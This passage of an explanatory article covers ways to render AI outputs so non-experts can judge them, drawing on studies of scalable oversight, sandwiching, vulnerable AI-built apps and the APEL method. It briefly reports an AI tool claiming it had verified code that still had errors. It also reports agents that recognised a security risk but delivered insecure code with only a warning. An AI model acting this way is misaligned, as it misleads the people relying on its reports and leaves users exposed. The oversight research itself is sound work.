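# Rendering AI outputs so that non-experts can judge them by eye

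## Why some AI outputs are hard to check, and what a rendering changes

AI systems write programs, proofs and plans for people who could not have written them and often cannot check them by reading. One response is to turn the output into something a person can look at, such as a running app, a diagram, a simulation or a few worked examples. This is called a *rendering*, and the program or AI model that produces it is the *renderer*. A rendering should let a *non-expert* see flaws in the output. A non-expert is someone who knows what they want from the output but cannot check it in its original form. A *flaw* is any way the output fails to do what that person wanted, including harm they never thought to rule out.

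Lewis (2025), in *Design opportunities for the psychology of programming after AI*, gives the example of a mathematics teacher who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a web page with nine coins in a 3×3 grid and buttons that flip all the coins in a row or column. The class will start with all heads and try to reach a position where only the centre coin shows tails. Claude returns a working program from a single prompt, but the teacher cannot read code and has to decide on other grounds whether to use the program.

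Lewis points out that trying each of the 11 buttons gives little assurance, because a button could fail only after a certain sequence of presses or only on certain patterns of coins. Nine coins have 512 arrangements, so testing the six flip buttons from every arrangement takes 3,072 presses, and even that shows that those buttons work only if the program keeps no hidden record of earlier presses. Asking the AI doesn't help much either. When Lewis asked Claude why anyone should trust the program, the answer included a formula for turning a row and column number into a position in a list. The formula is correct and relevant, but it doesn't help the teacher.

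People who don't program are already in this position with software they intend to rely on. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary school studies who had Google's tool build an app for managing school trips, then tested it and got its bugs corrected. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer tested an AI-built application in repeated rounds, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. In every round, the tool reported that it had verified its code, but the code still had errors.

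### Judging code by reading it

This problem is less severe for generated pictures. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* that people with no training in art can quickly tell whether they like an image, but they have no comparable way of judging a program.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, measured how well beginners read AI-written code. They recruited 32 students who had finished only one introductory programming course and gave each of them five tasks, for a total of 160 task instances. In each task, the student read a plain-language description of a small function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read a function that a language model had written for the same problem and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs. Half of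 the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might contain bugs. A prediction task counted as a success only if all three answers were right.

Students understood the description in 95 instances (59.3%) and the code in 52 (32.5%). Even when they had understood the description, they misunderstood the code more than half the time. They did significantly worse on faulty code, which is the case that matters for oversight. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else. They had apparently worked out what the function was supposed to do and assumed that the code did it.

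One of the problems requires a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. The faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, and it has a tidy comment above each step. A student who has never seen `[::-1]`, Python's notation for reversing a word, is unlikely to spot the error, and 18 of the 32 students reported encountering Python features they didn't know.

The 32.5% is how often students correctly predicted three exact outputs, which is harder than deciding whether to accept a program, so it isn't the share of programs they judged correctly. Half of the participants described cases in which they sensed that the code was wrong but could not work out what it would return. The code came from Code Llama, which the researchers chose in June 2024 and which newer models have since overtaken. The result is less dated than the code, because the study measured how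 well students understood what they read. These students had taken one programming course, and many people who now ask an AI for software have taken none.

More training does not remove the difficulty. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally reported understanding generated code less well than code they had written themselves. Training does seem to affect whether people check the code at all. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practise *vibe coding*, which means building software by prompting an AI and judging it mainly by running it. Non-developers, novices and professionals, 54 of each, held broadly similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. The only respondents who reported never checking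 were non-developers. These habits are self-reported, so people may well check less often than they say.

### What depends on these judgments

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs the second one scores highly. Training does not penalise a flaw that raters cannot see, and it favours the flaw if flawed answers look better than sound ones. *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), lists RLHF among the standard stages of training and describes the major addition of 2025, training against automatic checks such as the known answer to a math puzzle. These checks can replace raters only where somebody can write one, and that person may still test for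 the wrong thing.

People also have to judge AI outputs when agents carry out long tasks and a person signs off on the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, where leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. That definition doesn't require the human to understand the work, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That goes a bit far, since people have decent grounds for boarding an aeroplane they don't understand. But approval still needs some grounds, and a rendering could provide them.

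Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions. The first, from 2016, concerns making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Limited attention is also the problem for an engineer facing the output of a hundred agents. The second, from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The teacher with the coin program has this second problem, a lack of skill.

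Many proposals for checking AI outputs use other AI systems. In *debate*, for instance, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which made the better case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Renderings belong to a more modest option described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is to build interfaces that make review easier, for example by requiring agents to point to their important decisions.

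*Sandwiching* is the usual way to test whether such an aid works. Non-experts use the aid to supervise a model on a task they could not do or check alone. Experts, who can judge the result reliably, take part only at the end. The closer the non-experts come to what expert supervision would have achieved, the better the aid works.

In the 2022 experiment, people who answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either alone. Later results have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting a capable model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to customers ordering websites, using a system that broke each order into small multiple-choice questions. With Gemini 2.5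 Pro, the share of the customer's wishes that reached the written requirements rose from 36% in ordinary conversation to 55% with the system. But a language model played the customer in most of these tests, so they provide little evidence about what people can see.

### Looking instead of reading

Given the list *dog, cat, bird*, the correct word-reversing function returns *drib, god, tac*, and the faulty one returns *bird, dog, cat*. Even readers who don't know Python can see that the faulty function's words are not backwards. The idea under test is that some outputs are hard to read but easy to judge once someone runs or draws them.

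Karpathy made a version of this argument about speed in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025. When people work with AI, the machine mostly generates and the person mostly verifies, so the speed of the work depends on how fast the person can verify. A 1,000-line change arrives instantly, but somebody still has to make sure it introduces no bugs. Karpathy argued that graphical interfaces help because reading takes effort, while looking is "a highway to your brain". His example is a code editor that shows deleted lines in red and added lines in green, and lets the user accept the change with one keystroke. By May 2026, in *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output*, he was recommending that people ask for answers as web pages, and he expected interactive simulations to follow. Such outputs are also becoming easier to get. In a June 2026 remark quoted on Simon Willison's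 weblog, Karpathy said that people can now get explainers, visualizers and single-use apps just by asking.

All this concerns speed and comfort, and Karpathy offers no measurements of whether people catch more flaws. The red and green lines are also an awkward example for a non-expert, because the colours show which lines changed, but one still has to read the new lines to find out whether they are right.

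Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* makes the broader claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Wei writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. This overstates what a layperson can check, because a visitor can see within a minute that photos upload and comments appear, but not whether the site stores passwords in plain text or lets strangers open private messages. Wei does allow for exceptions, such as data-processing programs that take as long to follow as to write, and dietary advice that takes a moment to state but years to check.

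Alignment researchers disagree about how many cases are easy to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, and names this as the main point on which its author differs from him. Part of the intuition behind this view comes from the belief in computer science that many problems in a class called NP are harder to solve than to check. But NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't show that other outputs, such as a school-trip app, are easy to check.

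Looking at an output can help reveal a mistake in the request itself, which testing the output against that request would miss. Lewis once asked an AI tool for a simulation in which agents imitate whichever neighbour has behaved most like them, and told it to compare behaviour by cosine similarity. That measure compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, so it counts [1,1,1] and [9,9,9] as a perfect match. The program did exactly what Lewis had asked, so it would have passed any test based on the request. Lewis became suspicious because the results looked wrong, but finding the cause took a long time and a programmer's knowledge.

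### Programs, proofs and plans

A program is a set of written instructions, and its reader wants to know what a computer will do when it follows them. The most direct rendering is the running program. Other renderings show a few inputs for which two candidate programs give different outputs, along with those outputs, or show the program's values and steps as pictures.

A proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a theorem, and one wrong step can invalidate it. The most powerful rendering of a proof is a version in a formal language such as Lean, because a proof checker can verify every step. People then need to read only the statement of what the proof establishes. Anthropic has released a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, working largely on its own.

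A plan is a series of actions for a robot, a software agent or a group of people, and its flaws lie in consequences that haven't happened yet. A simulation can show these consequences in advance, and a planner can also show the rules the plan must obey. All three kinds of output can come with explanations in words. Business users, for instance, often have to judge an AI's answer by its explanation.

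### From a flaw to a rejection

The *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that the viewer rejects. For any rendering it breaks down, with P for probability, into

catch rate = P(the flaw reaches the screen) × P(the viewer notices it) × P(the viewer recognizes it as a flaw)

where each probability assumes that the step before it has succeeded. If half of all flaws reach the screen, viewers notice 80% of those, and they recognize 90% of what they notice as flaws, the catch rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The numbers are invented and the formula is bookkeeping, not a finding: it holds by the definition of conditional probability, provided that viewers reject an output exactly when they recognize a flaw in it. It is still useful for seeing where the losses occur. Perfect viewers would raise this catch rate only to 0.5, while a renderer that put every flaw on the screen would raise it to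 0.72.

Suppose that in the coin program the middle-row button fails to turn the centre coin. If the teacher never presses that button, the flaw stays off the screen. If the teacher presses it and glances at the grid, two coins turn instead of three, which is easy to miss. Now suppose that somebody presses each of the six flip buttons once, starting from all heads. In a sound program every coin turns twice and the grid returns to all heads. In the faulty one the centre coin turns only once and ends up tails, which is exactly the position the class is looking for. Everybody will notice it, and they may well take it for the solution. (No sound program can get there. Each press turns either two coins or none in the top-left 2×2 block, so the number of tails in that block stays even, and the target has one.)

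A renderer can also draw a flawed output as if it were sound, without any warning. Viewers can't detect this *silent failure*, however carefully they look. Viewers can also be too suspicious. A teacher who rejects every program has a perfect catch rate but is left without a coin game to use. A catch rate therefore means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that the viewer rejects.

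## Running a program and judging the result

The simplest way to render a program is to run it. The code goes into a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment where a faulty or malicious program can't damage anything else. The sandbox installs the libraries the code needs, starts the program and sends its screen to the person's browser. The person tries the program by clicking and typing, then accepts it, rejects it or picks the better of two versions. No AI model interprets the code, so the person sees what the program actually did, but only in that session and with their own inputs.

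Karpathy described working this way in the February 2025 post that popularized the term vibe coding: "I just see stuff, say stuff, run stuff, and copy paste stuff". Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video of people doing it and found a cycle of prompting, scanning the code quickly and trying out the app. Everyone in the videos could program, so they could turn to the code when the app didn't work properly, whereas a non-expert can only try the app.

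### Two programs side by side

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website built around this procedure. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed AI models each write a program for it. The site runs both programs in sandboxes and shows the results side by side once both are ready, because people might otherwise favour whichever appeared first. The visitor can use the programs, edit the code and ask for changes, and then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

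Over five months from February 2025, BigCodeArena collected more than 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept about 4,700 votes from conversations in which the visitor had made at least two requests and the code had run. They recruited 15 of the voters, all with programming experience. They know little about the other voters, but they advertised the site in open-source communities, so complete beginners were probably rare.

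The paper's motivating example is a request for an image gallery, answered by two programs. Both look reasonable as code, and it is hard to tell which is better by reading them. When they run, one shows a working grid of pictures and the other plainly falls short.

Zhuo and colleagues measured how seeing the results of running programs affects AI judges' agreement with human votes. They gave 15 AI models the same pairs of programs and asked each model to choose A, B or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as screenshots and logs. Thirteen of the 15 matched the human votes more often when they had the results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%, while one open model's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost 17 points on diagrams but only about three on web pages. This may be because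 the judges saw only opening screenshots, which can show a whole diagram but not how a web page responds when someone uses it.

These results don't measure how much running a program helps people judge it, because BigCodeArena had no group that voted from the code alone. To measure that, researchers would have to show some people only the code of programs with known flaws and let others run the programs. BigCodeArena also scored its AI judges by how well they matched the votes of people who had seen the programs run. A judge that sees the same results will match those votes better, even where the voters were wrong about the program.

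To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues had two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, run the programs from 470 of the conversations and vote again without seeing the original votes. The experts agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The visitors therefore agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did, which is decent evidence that they weren't voting carelessly. But the experts also judged by running the programs, so both groups could miss a flaw that didn't show on screen, and their agreement would be just as high. A vote for one program over another also doesn't mean that the preferred program is fit to use, since both may have the same flaw.

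### What half a minute of use can show

Some flaws are obvious as soon as the program runs. A crash leaves an error message or a blank page. Text may overlap, a button may do nothing, or the total below a short list may be plainly too small. One BigCodeArena request was for 25 coloured balls bouncing inside a rotating cylinder. If a ball drifts through the wall, anybody watching can see it, though a programmer might take a while to find the error in the collision code.

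AI models now make fewer mistakes of this kind. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on building web apps from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.77% in November 2026. If models keep getting better at the visible parts of a program, a larger share of the remaining flaws will be hidden.

Flaws that appear only under unusual conditions are much harder to find by trying a program out. BigCodeArena logged how people used the programs. Of the 5,557 sessions that Zhuo and colleagues analysed, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. People clicked about four to six times per session on average, depending on the type of program.

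If a flaw appears at random on one click in a hundred, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* clicks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 6% for six clicks, and it takes about 300 clicks to reach 95%. Real clicks aren't random, which probably lowers the chance further, because people tend to follow the ordinary path through an app and rare flaws tend to lie off it.

One BigCodeArena user asked for an event planner that would also handle guests' replies. The user picked a date, entered a time and a video link, and gave the event a placeholder name. They then complained that the design was boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, created a fuller event and checked that it appeared in the list. These checks were sensible, but none of the steps that Zhuo and colleagues describe involves a second person, even though the app is meant for inviting people.

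BigCodeArena's visitors had little at stake. Someone who plans to rely on an app will usually test it for longer, as the professor with the school-trip app did. Testers are also much more likely to find bugs if they choose inputs systematically than if they click around.

### Wrong numbers in a plausible result

*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 scientists, describes a case in which more time with the program would not have helped. A psychology doctoral student had asked ChatGPT for code to carry out the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program had to make all the signal's values non-negative, smooth the signal over a window of a certain length, and merge events close together so that none was counted twice.

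ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of code that ran but had two errors. The smoothing window was twice the right length, and a section labelled "merge close bursts" could never merge anything. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing odd until O'Brien asked.

The output understandably raised no suspicion. Suppose that smoothing replaces each point with the average of the points around it. To use invented numbers, a 50-millisecond burst of activity with a height of 1 keeps its full height under a 50-millisecond window, but a 100-millisecond window cuts it to 0.5. If the analysis counts only bursts above 0.6, it misses this one. The broken merging step raises the count by counting one interrupted burst as two, so the errors may partly cancel out. Whether or not they do, the plot shows a smooth curve with some peaks, and a researcher who doesn't already know how many peaks to expect has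 nothing to compare it with.

Nobody noticed the window error in the plot of the real data because nobody knew what the right answer looked like. Running the program on a flat signal with a single narrow spike would expose it. Averaging turns the spike into a flat-topped block as wide as the window, so a window twice the right length makes a block twice the right width. Anyone who knows the intended length can check the block's width against the axis of the plot, without reading any code.

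A flaw can also become visible too late. Another of O'Brien's interviewees gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of code that controlled data collection from a camera and asked for a new feature. The new version left out the lines that switched the cameras on. The missing data made the flaw obvious to the researcher the next day, but by then the night's recording was lost.

O'Brien's interviews can't show how often scientists miss errors. But running the code and looking at the output was the check they reported most often, and a larger survey found the same habit. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' accounts, written in 2025, of a task for which they had used AI. Many described more than one way of checking the result:

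| How the researcher judged the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other picture it produced | 16.2% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

The researchers also rated their confidence in their own checking. Their confidence was not reliably related to the methods they reported, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. So a person's confidence after looking at a result is a poor guide to how they checked it. The researchers described their methods from memory, and some may have done more than they wrote down.

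### Code that works and code that is secure

A secure program and an insecure one usually do the same thing for an honest user, so security flaws, or *vulnerabilities*, are especially hard to spot by running the program.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes that scores separately whether code works and whether it is secure. They searched the histories of open-source Python projects for features where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that somebody later fixed. For each of 186 cases, they deleted the feature and had an AI agent write a request that described what the feature should do but didn't mention the vulnerability. The agent under test then built the feature from that request.

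SusVibes runs functional tests on the result to check whether the feature works, and security tests to check whether the old vulnerability is back. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original faulty version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. Every task therefore has at least one known solution that works but is insecure.

With Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework, 57.0% of solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure. Someone who accepted every working solution would have accepted a vulnerability about four times in five. The vulnerability rate should be lower for ordinary features, since Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a human programmer had already made a security mistake.

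In one task the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. For accounts without a usable password, the agent's version refused immediately. The secure version runs a pretend check first so that every refusal takes about the same time. Without that check, an attacker can find out which usernames exist by timing the refusals. An ordinary user sees the same login page and refusal in both versions, and won't notice a slightly faster response.

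Newer models do better on SusVibes tasks, but most of their working solutions are still insecure. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on these tasks for the security company Endor Labs. About 87% of the model's solutions worked, and about 37% were also secure. Four days later, Compagna (2026) reported 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For both models, a little over 40% of the working solutions were secure, against about 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Endor Labs leaves out some tasks with overly strict tests and gives no credit for solutions that a model evidently remembered from training.

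Fable 5.1 was the only model on Endor Labs' leaderboard to solve a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the error log without logging in, and the log could contain sensitive data. An owner who opened the log would have seen the same text with or without the vulnerability.

Running the code doesn't show which solutions are secure, so somebody has to read them all. Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, but that the whole run created roughly $7,800 of human review. The estimate comes from Endor Labs, which has a commercial interest in security problems, but the reasoning holds whatever the exact sum.

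### Apps already online

SusVibes tasks are risky by design. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked instead at apps that people had put on the internet. They collected 9,041 open-source projects in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language requests, had written at least 90% of the code. These included 984 live web apps, from which the researchers picked 200 at random.

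Four AI audits of each of the 200 apps produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 2,125 candidates, and another AI agent tried to confirm these, partly by sending harmless probes to the live sites. Two of the researchers then examined the 1,287 that remained and counted a candidate only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two-thirds of which the researchers rated high or critical. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability.

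People published these AI-built apps with serious flaws, but Deng and colleagues did not audit a matching set of apps written by people, so the 91.0% doesn't show that AI-built apps are worse. The largest category was broken access control, meaning missing or faulty rules about who may see or change what. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities and affected 64.0% of the apps.

The researchers also traced how each vulnerability arose, and attribute 658 of them (55.5%) to what they call hidden security rules. These are requirements that safe software has to meet but that the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Users often don't notice when such a rule is broken, because nothing they can see changes.

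Some of the other vulnerabilities would have been easy to expose. In one app, the login code looked up the email address and let the person in, with a note to add the password check later. An owner who logged in with the right password would see no problem. Typing a wrong password would have shown the flaw in seconds, but people testing their own app have little reason to do that.

A better request only partly helps. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its earlier state and asked GPT-5.6 agents to build the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agents followed them too literally. Across all versions of the experiment, the vulnerability came back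 in 434 runs, and in 90 of these the agent had recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. Often it wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, and a warning in the code doesn't help an owner who doesn't read code.

Some apps expose private data without being attacked. In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that the security firm Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with four popular tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself. One showed which ships a company expected at which ports, and another gave details of active clinical trials across the UK. Others exposed a British cabinet supplier's full customer service conversations and a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

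Not all of the 380,000 are flaws, since most people who publish a web page want others to see it. Replit, one of the companies, said that users choose whether their apps are public. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate. But the researchers said that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The owner of such an app sees the same page whether it is public or private, but could check by opening its address on a device that has never logged in.

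### An app that looks the same with and without a rule

Suppose a physiotherapist asks an AI for an app where clients log in and read their treatment notes. Ana has three notes and Ben has two, all in one database. When Ana logs in, the page in her browser requests her notes from the database and displays what comes back.

A safe version of the app also has a database rule that lets people read only their own notes. An unsafe version lacks this rule, but its page is the same.

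With the rule, the database returns only the requested notes that the person is allowed to read; without it, the database returns every note requested. In ordinary use the page asks only for the user's own notes, so the results are the same either way, and the physiotherapist will see no difference however many times they log in as Ana. The rule matters only when somebody requests a note they aren't allowed to read, which anyone with a little skill can do by changing the requests their browser sends.

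A rendering is *faithful* if a difference in the output that matters to the judgment always makes a visible difference on the screen. The running app is not a faithful rendering of who may read the notes. Other requests make the difference visible:

| Request | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens the app | Ana's 3 notes | Ana's 3 notes |
| Ben opens the app | Ben's 2 notes | Ben's 2 notes |
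| Ben opens the web address of one of Ana's notes | Nothing | Ana's note, unless the page itself blocks it |
| Ben asks the database directly for all notes | Ben's 2 notes | All 5 notes |
| Someone who has not logged in asks the database for all notes | Nothing | All 5 notes |

The physiotherapist can make the third request by hand. They log in as Ana, open a note and copy its address, then log out, log in as Ben and paste the address. If Ana's note appears, the app has a serious flaw that anyone can see without training. Instead of assessing code, the physiotherapist decides whether Ben should be able to read the note, which they can judge better than any programmer. In another app the answer might be yes, for instance if Ben were the receptionist.

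Passing this test doesn't prove that the app is safe. The page may request a note only if it has that address *and* belongs to Ben, in which case Ben sees nothing even though anyone can read the database. The fourth and fifth requests avoid this problem by bypassing the page. Most people can't send them by hand, but a small program can send them and display the returned notes beside the name of whoever made the request. A vulnerability record cited by Deng and colleagues describes this kind of failure in real sites built with Lovable. Their databases had inadequate rules about who could read which rows, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in the record.

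Somebody still has to think of the test, and a physiotherapist who knew to worry about a second user might have asked for the rule in the first place. It therefore makes more sense for the tool's provider to run a standard set of these tests on every app and show the owner the results.

The number of checks grows quickly. Besides reading Ana's notes, Ben might change them, delete them or add new ones under her name. An app with three kinds of record, these four actions and three kinds of visitor (a client, a member of staff and a stranger) needs 36 checks. Owners could probably answer 36 questions like "should a stranger be able to delete an invoice?", though they might stop paying attention before the end.

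The checks also have to run again after every change, on old features as well as new ones. Deng and colleagues traced 110 of the vulnerabilities in their audit to protection that an agent had applied in one part of an app but not in others. In one case, the agent added a check on incoming requests for a new part of the app but left 11 older entry points without it.

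## Asking people about inputs on which candidate programs disagree

Anyone who tries out a program has to think of inputs that would expose a flaw, as the physiotherapist had to think of logging in as Ben. A computer can do this instead. An AI model writes several versions of the program, and a search finds a small input on which they give different results. The person then says which result is right for that input, without having to read code or watch a whole app run.

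### Why people shouldn't have to supply the examples

It would be simpler to use *programming by example*, in which a person gives a few inputs with the correct outputs and a system looks for a program that fits them. Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature, for example, can learn to shorten "Alan Mathison Turing" to "A.M. Turing".

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's examples are good enough for a computer to learn from. They asked 39 people, 14 without a computer science background, to teach a computer six operations on lists of numbers, such as finding the largest number or telling whether a list is in ascending order. Each person could give up to ten examples per operation. The researchers gave the examples to five systems that write programs and counted only the best result.

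For every operation, at least one system produced a perfect program from a specialist's examples, so the task was possible. The participants' examples often failed to produce one. Most sets led either to a perfect program or to one that did no better than guessing. For the sorting question, none of the 14 people without a computer science background got a perfect program. The computer scientists did no better overall. Randomly generated examples worked significantly better than the participants' own in several comparisons and were not significantly worse in any.

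One person gave [1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18], [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 1] as sorted lists and [3, 1, 12, 2, 7] as an unsorted one. All four examples are correct, but a system inferred from them that a list is sorted if its first number is below 2. The list [5, 6, 7] would have ruled this out. People who can't read the program don't know which wrong rule the system inferred, so it's hard for them to think of that example.

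These systems had only the examples to work from. A model that also reads a description of the task should need fewer examples, but it can still misread the description, and the person won't know how it did so. A computer that holds several candidate programs can run them all and find inputs on which their outputs differ.

### How APEL finds a revealing example

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system that asks people about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. The researchers tested it on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, using Spider, a public collection of English requests with SQL programs written by database experts.

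One request is for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate program lists the first names of dog owners and those of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. Another finds individual students who own both animals and returns their first names. Even an expert can easily miss the difference when reading the SQL. The two programs give the same answer unless two students share a first name, one with a dog and the other with a cat.

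APEL can show the annotator (the person answering its questions) a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The program that matches names returns "Alice", and the program that matches students returns nobody. Neither Alice owns both animals, so anyone who understands the request can see which answer is right.

To get its candidates, APEL sampled 4,000 programs per request from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. It discarded those that wouldn't run, grouped programs that gave identical results on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 largest groups. Each group counts as one candidate, and its starting probability is its share of the programs in those 16 groups.

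APEL then needs a database that will tell the candidates apart. It measures its uncertainty about which candidate is right by the *entropy* of their probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of candidate s, and the sum runs over all candidates. Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one candidate is certain, 1 when two are equally likely and 4 when sixteen are equally likely.

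The *expected information gain* of a database i is the amount by which APEL expects the annotator's answer to reduce this entropy:

IG(i) = H(p) − Σᵣ P(r) H(p after answer r)

The sum runs over the possible answers r, and P(r) is the probability APEL assigns to each. If all candidates return the same output on a database, the answer can't distinguish between them, so the gain is zero.

A huge database might separate the candidates very well, but nobody could work out the right answer from it. Zhong and colleagues therefore use a search they call "fuzz-then-drop". *Fuzzing* is a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then deletes a random 5% of the records. If this makes the database less informative, APEL tries deleting a different 5%, up to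 20 times, and keeps the best attempt. It continues shrinking the database, then picks the most informative version with no more than 30 records. It runs the whole search three times and removes any tables and columns that don't appear in any candidate.

The search doesn't guarantee the best possible database, and without further constraints it produces confusing ones. A random database may list the United States as part of Asia, or contain only one person when the question is who is youngest. To reduce this problem, APEL fills its databases with values from a real sample database. It also adds damaged versions of the candidates to the search, for example with the step that finds the minimum removed. If removing that step changes the answer, the table must contain more than one person.

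The annotator sees the request, the small database and up to six different outputs in random order, along with an option for "none of the above". APEL then updates each candidate's probability by Bayes' rule:

new p(s) ∝ p(s) × P(r | s(i))

Here s(i) is the output of candidate s on database i, and P(r | s(i)) is the chance that the annotator would give answer r if that output were correct. The symbol ∝ means that APEL rescales the results to add up to 1. Candidates that disagree with the annotator lose probability but stay on the list, because annotators make mistakes.

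### Two questions, worked through

Suppose candidates A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. APEL finds a database on which A returns one output and B and C both return another. The annotator chooses between the two outputs and is right 90% of the time.

A has half of the probability, so both answers are equally likely in APEL's calculation. A perfect annotator's answer would therefore provide 1 bit of information. The 10% error rate reduces this by 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

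If the annotator rejects A's output, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for C. They add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. Next, APEL finds a database on which only B returns a certain output, and the annotator chooses that output:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the answer against A | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
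| After the answer for B | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

APEL stops asking an annotator about a request once a candidate passes 0.9, so it stops here and returns B. It also stops after three questions, or when it can't find another useful database.

If the answer against A was a mistake, A still has a probability of 0.10, and one correct answer to a similar question would bring it back to 0.50. A system that eliminated A after the mistaken answer could not recover the correct program.

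The number of questions grows slowly with the number of candidates. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, prove a bound for a similar method that assumes correct answers and stops once a candidate passes 0.5. If the right candidate starts with probability p, at most 0.5, and every answer is sure to provide at least γ bits, the method asks at most

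⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

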